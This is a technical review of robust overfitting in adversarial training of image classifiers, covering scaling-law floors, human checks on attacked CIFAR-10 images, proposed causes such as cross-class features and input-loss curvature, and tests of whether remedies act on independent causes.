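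In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed this model first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. The leaderboard may lag behind current research. In July, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on RobustBench, the newest from 2024. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from extending the method by training classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal representations as well as using its images.

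ImageNet models remain much less robust, even against attacks half the size. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) reports a robust error of 50.3% for a ViT-B/16, a type of vision transformer, under AutoAttack at radius 4/255. Larger ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L models rank above it on RobustBench, so the lowest error on ImageNet is below 50%. The ViT-B/16 was trained for 300 epochs with strong augmentation, which suggests that newer architectures and training recipes have helped more on ImageNet than generated images have.

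### How far scaling could go

To predict the effect of still more data, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. With few exceptions, a network saw each image only once. They then fitted the loss on attacked test images with the formula

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the generated images.

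The fit showed that the record model from Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, had a robust error of 28.4%, compared with 29.3% for the record model. For high-quality images, network size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate.

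The formula predicts that robust error will level off near 10% even with perfect generated images. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the best model used.

This floor depends partly on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler power law with no constant $E$. It predicts a loss of 0.50 for $10^{25}$ operations and images from one of their better generators, which is below the floor of 0.55 or 0.56 that the formulas with a constant give for the same images. Their experiments used far fewer operations than that, so the curves alone can't show whether there is a floor.

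### Errors that no model could avoid

Human performance on the attacked images is better evidence for a floor. Under AutoAttack, the best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to classify the attacked versions of those images, and they got about 64% right. If they would also have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their overall error would be 9.5%, close to the predicted floor.

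The attack accounts for only part of that 9.5%. CIFAR-10 images are just 32 pixels across, and the people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so they must have misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions too.

To isolate the attack's effect on what an image shows, the researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers, or one confident person, gave the original label. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had drawn a recognizable object of that class. In one image labeled "horse", people no longer saw a horse. Most of the other invalid images showed nothing clear.

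The benchmark counts a classifier as wrong if it labels an invalid image by what the image shows after the attack. These images account for 7.3 points of the best model's 26.3% robust error, which leaves about 19 points for better training to remove. Without them, the model's error is 20.5% and the estimated human error is 3.5%.

The estimate is rough, since all three people belonged to the research team and a larger group might recognize more of the images. But the true floor could also be higher than 7%, because AutoAttack was designed to fool the network, and an attack designed to change what people see could make other test images invalid as well.

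## Other proposed causes and the experiments behind them

Enough extra data removes the late rise in robust test error, but this doesn't show what causes the rise. Besides label noise, memorization of hard or small-loss examples, and sharp minima in weight space, researchers have blamed the loss of features that several classes share, the clean images underneath the attacks, the shape of the loss around each image, and the objective that the attack maximizes. Each explanation has an experiment behind it, but most of these experiments change other things besides the proposed cause.

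### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues argue that an adversarially trained network at first learns both cross-class features, which classes share, such as the wheels on cars and trucks, and class-specific features, such as a deer's antlers. Wheels help the network rule out frogs and cats, but they also raise the truck logit on a picture of a car, and with a one-hot label any probability on "truck" adds to the loss. Once the training loss is fairly low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels. It then has less evidence to use when an attack disturbs a new image.

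To measure this, they use the last layer of the network, which computes the logit of class $i$ as a sum over features, $\sum_k g_k(x)\,W_{ik}$. The separate terms of that sum form an attribution vector, which records how much each feature contributes. Averaging it over the attacked test images of class $i$ gives $A_i$. They then compare every pair of classes by cosine similarity and add up the positive values:

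$$C_{ij} = \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|}, \qquad \text{CAS} = \sum_{i \ne j} \max(C_{ij}, 0).$$

CAS stands for class attribution similarity. Suppose the terms for wheels, a car's roof and a truck's cargo bed are (3, 1, 0) for cars and (3, 0, 1) for trucks. The similarity is then 0.9. If the network comes to rely mostly on the roof and the cargo bed, the terms might become (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and the similarity would drop to 0.1.

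On CIFAR-10, CAS rises until the best checkpoint and then falls steeply:

| Radius | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best | CAS, final | Robust test error, epoch 10 (%) | Best (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 63.1 | 52.2 | 57.5 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 70.2 | 61.3 | 65.9 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 76.2 | 68.7 | 71.9 |

The drop in CAS and the late rise both shrink at larger radii. At 2/255, CAS hardly changes between the best and final checkpoints. Wei and colleagues found the same late drop on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under an $\ell_2$ attack, and in a small vision transformer. After catastrophic overfitting, CAS was only 2.1.

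But CAS alone doesn't determine robustness. At radius 8/255, the final model has about half the CAS of the model at epoch 10, yet its robust error is 5.6 points lower.

#### A three-class model

Wei and colleagues support their explanation with a simplified model. Each of three classes has one feature of its own and shares one feature with each of the others. All features have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier gives weight $w_1$ to class-specific features and $w_2$ to shared ones, and its expected loss under attack, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, is

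$$(2\epsilon - \mu)\,w_1 + \Big(2\epsilon - \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\Big)w_2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2).$$

Minimizing the loss sets $w_2$ to zero above a radius of $\tfrac12(\mu - \sigma/\sqrt\pi)$, while $w_1$ stays positive up to a radius of $\mu/2$. The first threshold includes the extra $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$ term because the strongest rival class benefits from whichever shared feature is larger. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma/\sqrt\pi = 0.5$, the classifier drops the shared features at 0.25 and keeps its class-specific ones up to 0.5. A second theorem shows that dropping the shared features is a mistake, because increasing $w_2$ up to the value of $w_1$ always makes the correct class more likely to beat any given rival under attack.

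The theorems compare finished classifiers, not stages of a training run. Gradient descent on this loss would move $w_2$ steadily towards its final value, so the model can't reproduce the rise and fall of CAS.

#### The effect of soft labels

Soft labels weaken the penalty for giving some probability to "truck" on a picture of a car. In the three-class model, if a share $\beta$ of the label moves to the other classes, shared features disappear at a larger radius, $\tfrac12(\mu/(1-\beta) - \sigma/\sqrt\pi)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the radius in the example rises from 0.25 to 0.31. In networks trained with distillation, Wei and colleagues found little difference in CAS between the best and final checkpoints.

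The model represents distillation as uniform label smoothing, but in real networks uniform smoothing leaves most of the late rise in robust test error in place. Soft labels also discourage memorization, so the network may keep features shared between classes as a by-product. CAS would probably fall if a network came to rely on memorized details of single images, since classes rarely share such details. A better test would directly reward the network for keeping its shared features, with the data and labels unchanged.

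### Clean images or perturbations

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, asked whether the late rise comes from the training images or from the changes that attacks make to them. Yu, Han and colleagues had already prevented the rise by removing small-loss examples. The new experiment treats each of those examples as two factors, a clean image and a perturbation. It trains a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as usual for 100 epochs and then continues in three ways:

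1. The baseline run attacks every image as before.
2. Another run drops every image whose loss under attack is below 1.5.
3. The last run keeps those images but trains on them without an attack.

Dropping the images greatly reduced robust overfitting, whereas keeping them but removing the attack left it severe. Since these two runs differ only in whether the clean images are present, Yu, Shi and colleagues conclude that clean images cause robust overfitting. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, with a Wide ResNet-34-10 and with TRADES.

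The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Training on an image without an attack is ordinary training, which leaves networks with almost no robustness, so the run without attacks may have removed one cause of rising robust error and added another. The design also can't include a run with the perturbations but no images, so it can't show whether the harm requires both.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that the perturbation matters too. It varies the attack radius on small-loss images only, and tests all models with AutoAttack at 8/255:

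| Radius on small-loss images | Best (%) | Final (%) | Late rise (points) | Gain beyond early stopping (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.83 | 63.39 | 8.56 | −11.13 |
| 4/255 | 53.74 | 60.89 | 7.15 | −8.63 |
| 8/255 (plain training) | 52.26 | 58.58 | 6.32 | – |
| 12/255 | 51.41 | 54.64 | 3.23 | −2.38 |
| 16/255 | 50.89 | 53.76 | 2.87 | −1.50 |
| 24/255 | 53.14 | 55.37 | 2.23 | −3.11 |

The late rise shrinks by almost three quarters between the weakest and strongest attacks on the same clean images, which suggests that the images alone are not responsible for it. Yu, Shi and colleagues describe training at 16/255 as almost free of robust overfitting, but nearly three points of late rise remain, and none of the final models beats early stopping. Stronger attacks also make the images harder to fit. At 16/255, clean error at the end of training was 23.2%, compared with 16.1% for plain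 training.

#### Non-effective features

Yu, Shi and colleagues explain their results with "non-effective features", which are robust on the training images but not on test images. A feature is robust if it still predicts the label under an attack of a given size. Non-effective features arise because robustness depends on the network as well as the image, and the network fits its training images better than new ones. As the network fits the training set more closely, it learns more of these features, until they outweigh the useful ones and robust test error rises.

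To test this, they kept the network from doing too well on its training images. Whenever small-loss images made up more than a set share of a batch, they applied AugMix, a random mixture of image distortions, to those images until the share fell. Lowering the limit from 100% to 20% cut the late rise in error under AutoAttack from 6.2 to 1.9 points. But the lowest final error, 55.6% at a limit of 60%, was 3.3 points higher than with early stopping. The 20% limit also lowered the best checkpoint's error under PGD-20 by 3.8 points but raised it under AutoAttack by 2.6, so part of the apparent improvement was resistance to PGD alone.

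Neither experiment measures non-effective features directly. The definition nearly restates the problem, since robust overfitting already means that robustness on the training images doesn't carry over to new ones. The explanation is also hard to contradict. Yu, Shi and colleagues use it to account for two reweighting methods with opposite aims: one reduces the influence of small-loss examples, and the other raises their loss.

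### The loss around each image

Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, studied how the loss changes when the image changes. (Flatness in weight space concerns changes to the weights instead.) For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i + \frac12 \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,\delta_i\delta_j.$$

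The first term is the clean loss. Li and Spratling call the sum of the other two adversarial variance. It is the loss that the attack adds, and it depends on the slope and curvature of the loss around the image. Adversarial training therefore works roughly like ordinary training with a penalty on slope and curvature in the attack's direction.

One proposed explanation for robust overfitting is that minimizing the clean loss makes the network more vulnerable on new images than on training images, while the penalty that limits this effect weakens during training. The difference in adversarial variance between training and test images also keeps growing in ordinary training, but this doesn't show up in robust test error, which is already close to 100%.

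#### Subtracting the clean loss

To isolate the clean loss, they trained Wide ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 with the objective

$$L(x+\delta) - \alpha L(x).$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the gap between training and test loss under attack shrank. But subtracting the clean loss also changes the balance of the objective, which is roughly $(1-\alpha)L(x)$ plus the adversarial variance. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the adversarial variance has twice as much weight relative to the clean loss as it does at $\alpha = 0$. The smaller gap could come from either change. At $\alpha = 1$, a network could bring the objective to zero by giving every image the same probabilities, which would close the gap but make the network useless as a classifier.

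These runs used a one-step attack, and Li and Spratling reported the gap in loss, not robust test error. The experiment therefore supports a link between clean training and the generalization gap, but it doesn't show that the late rise in robust test error shrinks. TRADES also minimizes the clean loss, yet its late rise is smaller than PGD training's, so the balance between the clean loss and the penalty may matter more than whether the clean loss is included.

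#### Weakening attacks

The other half of the explanation concerns the training attack, whose effectiveness Li and Spratling measured as the loss it adds divided by the loss that PGD-50 adds. For example, if an image has a clean loss of 0.5, and the training attack raises it to 1.3 while PGD-50 raises it to 1.5, the effectiveness is 0.8. For PGD-10, effectiveness declined during training while curvature increased.

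Two further experiments tested both directions of cause and effect. In the first, a robust network was trained for one epoch on strong PGD-20 perturbations that had been weakened, either by shrinking them or by reversing the sign of a random share of the changes. The weaker the perturbations, the more curved the loss became. In the second, FGSM and PGD-10 were used to attack networks with different amounts of curvature. Both attacks were less effective where curvature was high, especially FGSM. These results suggest a feedback loop in which a curved loss weakens the attack and a weaker attack lets the loss become more curved.

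The loop is plausible, but weaker perturbations also make the training images easier to fit. The loop also fits poorly with the finding that robust test error rises less late in training when the radius is small, since small-radius attacks penalize slope and curvature least.

#### Smoothing the loss directly

If curvature causes the late rise in robust test error, reducing it should help. Li and Spratling's method, AdvLC, penalizes differences between a network's logits for the clean image and for its attacked version, counting only the largest 10% of differences in each batch. They compared it with several older methods on a PreAct ResNet-18. An input-gradient penalty discourages steep slopes in the loss, and CURE discourages the slope from changing near an image. Consistency trains the network to make similar predictions on attacked versions of an image and of an augmented copy.

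The curvature column adds up the absolute values of the 20 largest eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix for test images at the end of training. Robust test error is under AutoAttack:

| Training | Curvature | Best (%) | Final (%) | Late rise (points) | Gain beyond early stopping (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 0.117 | 53.50 | 59.58 | 6.08 | – |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.051 | 53.55 | 58.10 | 4.55 | −4.60 |
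| CURE | 0.020 | 53.76 | 57.62 | 3.86 | −4.12 |
| AdvLC | 0.033 | 51.27 | 54.89 | 3.62 | −1.39 |
| Consistency | 0.026 | 51.89 | 52.34 | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| AdvLC with weight averaging | 0.018 | 49.45 | 50.27 | 0.82 | 3.23 |

Every method reduced both curvature and the late rise, as the explanation predicts. But CURE ended with less curvature than Consistency, and its late rise was more than eight times as large. Low curvature is therefore not enough to prevent robust overfitting, and Consistency probably works largely because of augmentation. AdvLC beats early stopping only when combined with weight averaging. Li and Spratling acknowledge that they haven't explained why minimizing the clean loss leads to robust overfitting.

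### An attack with the wrong objective

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) traces robust overfitting to the loss that the attack maximizes. In the usual formulation, the attack maximizes the same cross-entropy that training minimizes, which makes it a zero-sum game. Minimizing cross-entropy works for training because, up to a constant factor, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, so lowering it pushes the error down, but raising it doesn't guarantee that the attack causes a misclassification.

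An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example within its reach. Suppose such an attack on a ten-class network can reach either of two outcomes. In the first, the correct class gets a probability of 0.11, one wrong class gets 0.09 and the other eight get 0.10 each. The network still classifies the input correctly, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. In the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and a wrong class gets 0.51, so the network misclassifies the input with a cross-entropy of only 0.71. The attack ends at the first outcome because its cross-entropy is higher.

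Robey and colleagues therefore give the two sides different objectives:

$$\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\eta^*), y\big), \qquad \eta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\eta\| \le \epsilon}\; \max_{j \ne y}\,\big[f_\theta(x+\eta)_j - f_\theta(x+\eta)_y\big].$$

Training still minimizes cross-entropy, but the attack maximizes the amount by which a wrong logit exceeds the correct one. An adversarial example exists within the radius exactly when that amount can be made positive there.

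The BETA (best targeted attack) algorithm runs a separate gradient attack towards every wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. Used as a test attack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models, it gave a robust error within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's and ran about five times as fast. However, the theoretical guarantee requires an exact maximum, which gradient steps only approximate.

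#### Training with BETA

When Robey and colleagues used BETA to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the late rise almost vanished. The table gives robust test error under PGD-40 and under APGD, the improved form of PGD in AutoAttack:

| Training attack | PGD-40, best (%) | PGD-40, final (%) | Late rise (points) | APGD, best (%) | APGD, final (%) | Late rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 54.09 | 60.55 | 6.46 | 55.64 | 57.38 | 1.74 |
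| BETA, 5 steps | 56.06 | 57.44 | 1.38 | 58.56 | 58.98 | 0.42 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 54.78 | 55.00 | 0.22 | 55.68 | 55.88 | 0.20 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 50.80 | 51.30 | 0.50 | 54.73 | 54.75 | 0.02 |

The gains over early stopping are modest. Under APGD, the final model trained with ten-step BETA is 0.2 points worse than the best checkpoint from plain training, and the one trained with twenty-step BETA is 0.9 points better. For plain training, APGD finds fewer errors than PGD-40 at the final checkpoint, which is odd because APGD is usually the stronger attack. The comparison includes no AutoAttack results for these networks.

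BETA also changes the amount of search, not only the objective. With ten classes, it runs nine attacks on every image, so ten-step BETA takes 90 attack steps where PGD takes ten. The extra search may account for some of the benefit. Two simple controls would help separate the causes: PGD training with nine restarts on the cross-entropy, and training with a single attack on the margin.

The same experiments contain evidence against this explanation. Ten-step BETA found 3.1 points more error than ten-step PGD at the plain run's best checkpoint, but 0.3 points less at the final checkpoint. If a mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error caused the late rise in robust error, the gap between the attacks should have grown during that rise, but it disappeared.

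### Telling the explanations apart

Wang, Li and colleagues describe a process that could connect several of these explanations. Before the learning-rate cut, an attack can make the network classify a cat as a dog by adding faint patterns that the network associates with dogs. After the cut, the network fits the attacked image and learns to treat those patterns as evidence for "cat". An attack can then make the network classify a new picture of a dog as a cat by strengthening patterns that dogs already have.

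One experiment used saved copies of attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60. Later checkpoints classified most of these images correctly if the learning rate had been cut, but fewer than 25% if it had not.

The mislearned dog patterns fit the definition of non-effective features because they are reliable only on training images. Fitting them requires a decision boundary that bends around individual images, which would produce curvature around those images and perhaps the loss of flatness in weight space that Stutz and colleagues measured. Greater reliance on such patterns could also lower CAS. These findings may therefore reflect the same close fitting, observed in features, images and weights. Confirming this inference would require measuring all of these effects in the same runs.

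The explanations differ on where the harmful patterns come from. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that the attack adds them, so removing the attack from small-loss images after the learning-rate cut should reduce the late rise in robust test error. Yu, Shi and colleagues tried this, and the rise remained severe. That result fits their own explanation and also Li and Spratling's, because the network then minimizes the clean loss on those images. It isn't decisive, since ordinary training on part of the data weakens robustness anyway.

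Two-class problems offer a cleaner test of the cross-class explanation. Wei and colleagues note that features shared by both classes can't affect the choice between them, so forgetting those features can't raise robust error. Memorization still can raise it, as it does in the two-class theoretical model in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. If a network trained only on cats and dogs showed the usual late rise in robust error, forgetting cross-class features could not be the cause.

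Forgetting useful features and learning wrong patterns should also produce different new errors. Forgetting wheels, for example, should mainly increase confusion between dissimilar classes, because wheels help to distinguish a car from a frog but not from a truck. Mislearned patterns should produce errors in the reverse direction. If the network often mistook attacked cats for dogs during training, it should later mistake more attacked dogs for cats in testing. Wang, Li and colleagues found that this correlation between training and test errors grew after the learning-rate cut, and they found hardly any correlation without a cut.

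The explanation based on the attack's objective has trouble explaining when robust test error starts to rise. In the runs by Wang, Li and colleagues, the error did not rise without a learning-rate cut, and deeper cuts made the rise larger. Cross-entropy differs from classification error at every learning rate, so the mismatch alone can't explain why the rise starts at the cut. However, Dong, Liu and Shang did see a rise at a constant rate. If PGD were simply missing adversarial examples, BETA should also find many among the training images that an overfitted network appears to classify robustly, which would be easy to check.

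## Whether small gains show several independent causes

Most remedies for robust overfitting improve on early stopping by three points at most. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen causes, but the small gains are little evidence that each remedy addresses only one of several independent causes. The best remedies already remove nearly all of the late rise in robust test error, and most of the error that remains was there before the rise began.

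### The argument and who makes it

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each remedy targets one cause of robust overfitting.
2. The remedy removes that cause completely.
3. The error that remains is due to overfitting.
4. Therefore, other independent causes must produce the remaining error.

Several of the papers discussed so far make parts of this argument, but none makes all of it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggested that a network fits the attacked images it sees early in training and then adapts poorly to later ones. *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) describes this as their hypothesis about "one reason" for robust overfitting. It then lists other teams' explanations, which are label noise, memorized one-hot labels and sharp minima, but does not argue that these causes act separately.

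*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* names sharp loss landscapes and memorization as key factors and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies, but does not infer from this that robust overfitting has independent causes. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites work on smoothing, harmful subsets of the training data, and training dynamics without choosing among them. Wei and colleagues present their account of cross-class features as a refinement of earlier explanations, not as an additional cause.

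Hameed and Buesser (2022) came closest to testing the argument in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*. They called most explanations of robust overfitting conflicting, and combined two remedies based on opposite explanations to see whether the benefits would add up.

### Late rises and gains side by side

The table collects results on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. "ResNet-18" includes the PreAct version. Figures in different rows come from different baselines, so small differences between remedies mean little.

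| Network and test attack | Remedy | Late rise without remedy (points) | Late rise with remedy (points) | Gain beyond early stopping (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Weight averaging | 5.2 | 6.1 | −3.7 |
| | AWP | 5.2 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| | Weight perturbation for small-loss examples | 5.91 | 0.38 | 2.33 |
| | Tuned self-distillation | 5.93 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| | Annealing self-distillation | 5.62 | 3.20 | −1.63 |
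| | Temporal ensembling | 5.90 | 0.97 | 1.88 |
| | Random label flips (NoiLIn) | 4.79 | 0.81 | −0.16 |
| | Consistency | 6.08 | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, AutoAttack | AWP | 6.1 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| | Weight perturbation for small-loss examples | 6.04 | 0.09 | 2.43 |
| | Tuned self-distillation | 6.25 | 0.46 | 1.42 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, AutoAttack | 500,000 generated images | 9.08 | −0.01 | 8.40 |
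| Wide ResNet-28-10, A³ | Pruning the hardest 10% | 5.7 | about 3.8 | −3.0 |
| ResNet-18, PGD-40 | Ten-step BETA | 6.46 | 0.22 | −0.91 |

The only new method here is Wu, Wang and Chen's annealing self-distillation, which softens the labels using an average of the network's own weights. The small-loss weight perturbation is from Yu, Han and colleagues, and the tuned self-distillation is from Dong, Liu and Shang.

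On ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, six of the eight remedies remove at least 83% of the late rise in robust test error, but their gains beyond early stopping range from −0.2 to 2.3 points. A remedy's success at stopping robust overfitting is therefore a poor predictor of how much it improves on early stopping.

Data augmentation shows the same pattern. *AROID* (2023) compared several kinds on a Wide ResNet-34-10, where the baseline had a late rise of 5.6 points. AutoAugment, a learned set of image distortions, cut the rise to 0.5 points and ended 1.8 points better than early stopping. CutMix left a rise of 3.5 points and ended 2.4 points worse than early stopping. The paper's own method, which chooses distortions for each image during training, cut the rise to 0.9 points.

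### Where the remaining error comes from

A remedy's gain beyond early stopping has two parts. Let $B$ be the robust test error at the plain run's best checkpoint, $B'$ the error at the remedy's best checkpoint, and $R$ the error of the remedy's final model. Then

$$B - R = (B - B') - (R - B').$$

The gain is the improvement in the best checkpoint minus the late rise that the remedy leaves. This is 1.70 − 0.25 = 1.45 points for tuned self-distillation and 2.71 − 0.38 = 2.33 points for the small-loss weight perturbation.

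Removing the rest of the late rise would therefore add only 0.25 points to the first gain and 0.38 to the second. Both final models still misclassify about half of the attacked test images. If "overfitting" means the late rise, nearly all of the remaining error comes from something else.

One could reply that harmful memorization starts before the best checkpoint, while useful learning still outweighs it. Suppose that after this checkpoint, useful learning would lower robust test error by 2 points, while memorization raises it by 8. Without a remedy, the error therefore rises by 6 points. A remedy that prevents all of this memorization removes the whole cause, yet its final error is only 2 points below that of the early-stopped model. In this example, the size of the gain depends on how much useful learning remains, not on the number of causes.

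Memorization before the best checkpoint could add to the possible gain, but probably not much. At the best checkpoint in the 110-epoch log, robust error on the training images was almost as high as on the test images, so there was little memorization to undo.

The remaining error is more plausibly due to overfitting for weight averaging and annealing self-distillation, where robust test error still rises late in training by 6.1 and 3.2 points, respectively. But there is little reason to think that either method fully removed the cause it was meant to address.

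### One target, completely removed

A remedy's name is a poor guide to what it changes. Annealing self-distillation acts on labels, but Wu and colleagues found that it also made the loss flatter with respect to both the weights and the images. In the comparison by Stutz and colleagues, many kinds of remedy were also associated with flatter minima.

Weight perturbation also changes how confidently a network fits its training images. Hameed and Buesser tracked the probability that a ResNet-18 gave to the correct class. In plain training, the average probability rose above 0.5 after the learning-rate cut, and more than 40% of the training images reached a loss below 0.5 (a probability above 0.61). With small-loss weight perturbation, the average was about 0.4 at epoch 200, and only 20% of images had a loss below 0.5. With temporal ensembling, the share of these low-loss images was between the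 other two, although the method was designed to prevent overconfidence on high-loss images.

Two different treatments of the same images can also have much the same effect. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* reports that slightly softening the labels of the hardest images raised robust accuracy about as much as removing those images did. Softening the labels of easy images lowered robust accuracy. Both removing an image and softening its label make the network less likely to memorize that image with full confidence.

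Whether a remedy completely removes its target depends on the settings. Self-distillation with fixed settings left 2.43 points of late rise. Someone who had seen only that result might have attributed the remaining rise to a second cause, but tuning the settings removed nearly all of it.

Dong, Liu and Shang found the same pattern for other networks and for one-step training. For a Wide ResNet-28-5, the late rise in test error under AutoAttack was 6.96 points in plain training, 2.68 with the fixed settings and 0.37 with the tuned ones. For a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with FGSM, the figures were 6.57, 1.21 and 0.36. In both cases, incomplete treatment accounts for most of the rise that remained with the fixed settings.

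The tuned result also holds across different attacks. The late rise fell from 7.64 to 0.34 points under PGD-1000, from 4.57 to 0.06 under Square Attack, and from 4.13 to 0.20 under RayS, an attack that sees only the predicted class. Extending training from the usual 160 epochs to 400 did not bring the rise back, so self-distillation seems to do more than delay it.

### Three models of a six-point rise

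A remedy that removed only some of the overfitting would not show that the remaining causes were independent. Evidence of independence has to come from combining remedies. Suppose robust test error rises by 6 points late in a training run without any remedy, and researchers have two remedies, A and B.

In the additive model, two separate causes contribute 4 and 2 points of robust test error, and each remedy removes only its own cause. The two remedies together remove all 6 points.

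In the shared-process model, both remedies slow the same harmful process. If that process adds 6 points of robust test error and each remedy alone reduces this to one sixth, each removes 5 points. Using both leaves one thirty-sixth, or about 0.2 points, so together they remove nearly all 6.

The causes could also be jointly necessary. For example, the late rise might require both images that the network can only memorize and labels that train it to be certain about them. Removing either would then eliminate all 6 points.

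| Model | A alone removes | B alone removes | Sum of the two | Both together remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive causes | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| One shared process | 5 | 5 | 10 | about 6 |
| Jointly necessary causes | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

In the additive model, the separate removals cannot sum to more than the whole rise. For a PreAct ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, tuned self-distillation removes 96% of its baseline's late rise (5.93 to 0.25 points), and small-loss weight perturbation removes 94% of its own (5.91 to 0.38). These sum to far more than 100%. If the rise has the same composition in both baselines, at least 89% of it must be removable by either method alone.

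This is strong evidence against separate causes that each have their own remedy, but not against there being several causes. Suppose again that two causes contribute 4 and 2 points, but that each remedy removes five sixths of both. Each remedy used alone then removes 5 points, as in the shared-process model. A broad remedy, such as one that keeps a network from fitting any image too closely, could work this way.

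### Temporal ensembling with weight perturbation

Hameed and Buesser chose two remedies whose rationales seem opposed. Temporal ensembling comes from work that attributes robust overfitting to high-loss images, while weight perturbation targets small-loss images. They trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with each remedy alone, with both, and with neither, five times per setting. The table shows average robust test error under AutoAttack at radius 8/255.

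| Dataset | Training | Best (%) | Final (%) | Late rise (points) | Gain beyond early stopping (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 51.96 | 57.36 | 5.40 | – |
| | Temporal ensembling | 50.01 | 51.05 | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| | Weight perturbation | 49.57 | 50.04 | 0.47 | 1.92 |
| | Both | 49.33 | 49.54 | 0.21 | 2.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD training | 74.95 | 80.03 | 5.08 | – |
| | Temporal ensembling | 73.81 | 74.90 | 1.09 | 0.05 |
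| | Weight perturbation | 72.86 | 73.52 | 0.66 | 1.43 |
| | Both | 72.92 | 73.42 | 0.50 | 1.53 |
| SVHN | PGD training | 54.41 | 60.03 | 5.62 | – |
| | Temporal ensembling | 54.19 | 60.35 | 6.16 | −5.94 |
| | Weight perturbation | 48.40 | 50.80 | 2.40 | 3.61 |
| | Both | 48.43 | 50.11 | 1.68 | 4.30 |

On CIFAR-10, temporal ensembling removes 4.36 points of the late rise and weight perturbation removes 4.93, but together they remove only 5.19. Scaled to a 6-point rise, these figures become 4.8, 5.5 and 5.8, very close to those in the shared-process example. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100.

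The improvements at the best checkpoint also overlap. On CIFAR-10, temporal ensembling lowers the best checkpoint's error by 1.95 points and weight perturbation lowers it by 2.39, but together they lower it by only 2.63. So the overlap doesn't occur only because there is almost no late rise in error left to remove.

Hameed and Buesser concluded that combining the remedies did not compound their improvements. On CIFAR-10, the combined final model is still half a point better than weight perturbation alone. That difference is about three standard errors over five runs, so the small improvement is probably real. Clean error also rises by one point.

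One difference in the settings weakens the test. On all three datasets, the temporal ensembling penalty had a maximum weight ten times lower when combined with weight perturbation than when used alone (30 instead of 300 on CIFAR-10). The full weight might have helped more, or it might have kept the network from learning.

SVHN doesn't fit the shared-process pattern. Temporal ensembling alone fails there, but adding it to weight perturbation lowers the final error by another 0.7 points. Hameed and Buesser attribute the failure to timing. The network fits SVHN with high confidence very early, so the averaged predictions are already overconfident when temporal ensembling starts at epoch 90. Weight perturbation may slow this early fitting enough for temporal ensembling to help. Starting the ensembling earlier would test the timing explanation, which doesn't assume a different cause for SVHN.

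### Annealing self-distillation with weight smoothing

Wu and colleagues combined a label remedy with two weight remedies. The label remedy, annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR), keeps an exponential moving average of the network's weights and uses this averaged network to soften the labels, so it needs no separately trained teacher.

For each image, the program first divides the averaged network's logits by a temperature, which falls during training from 2.5 to 2 on CIFAR-10. This gives a set of probabilities $P_t$. It then blends them with the one-hot label $y$:

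$$P = \lambda_i P_t + (1-\lambda_i)\,y, \qquad \lambda_i = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\lambda - (P_t^{\text{top}} - P_t^{\text{correct}})\big).$$

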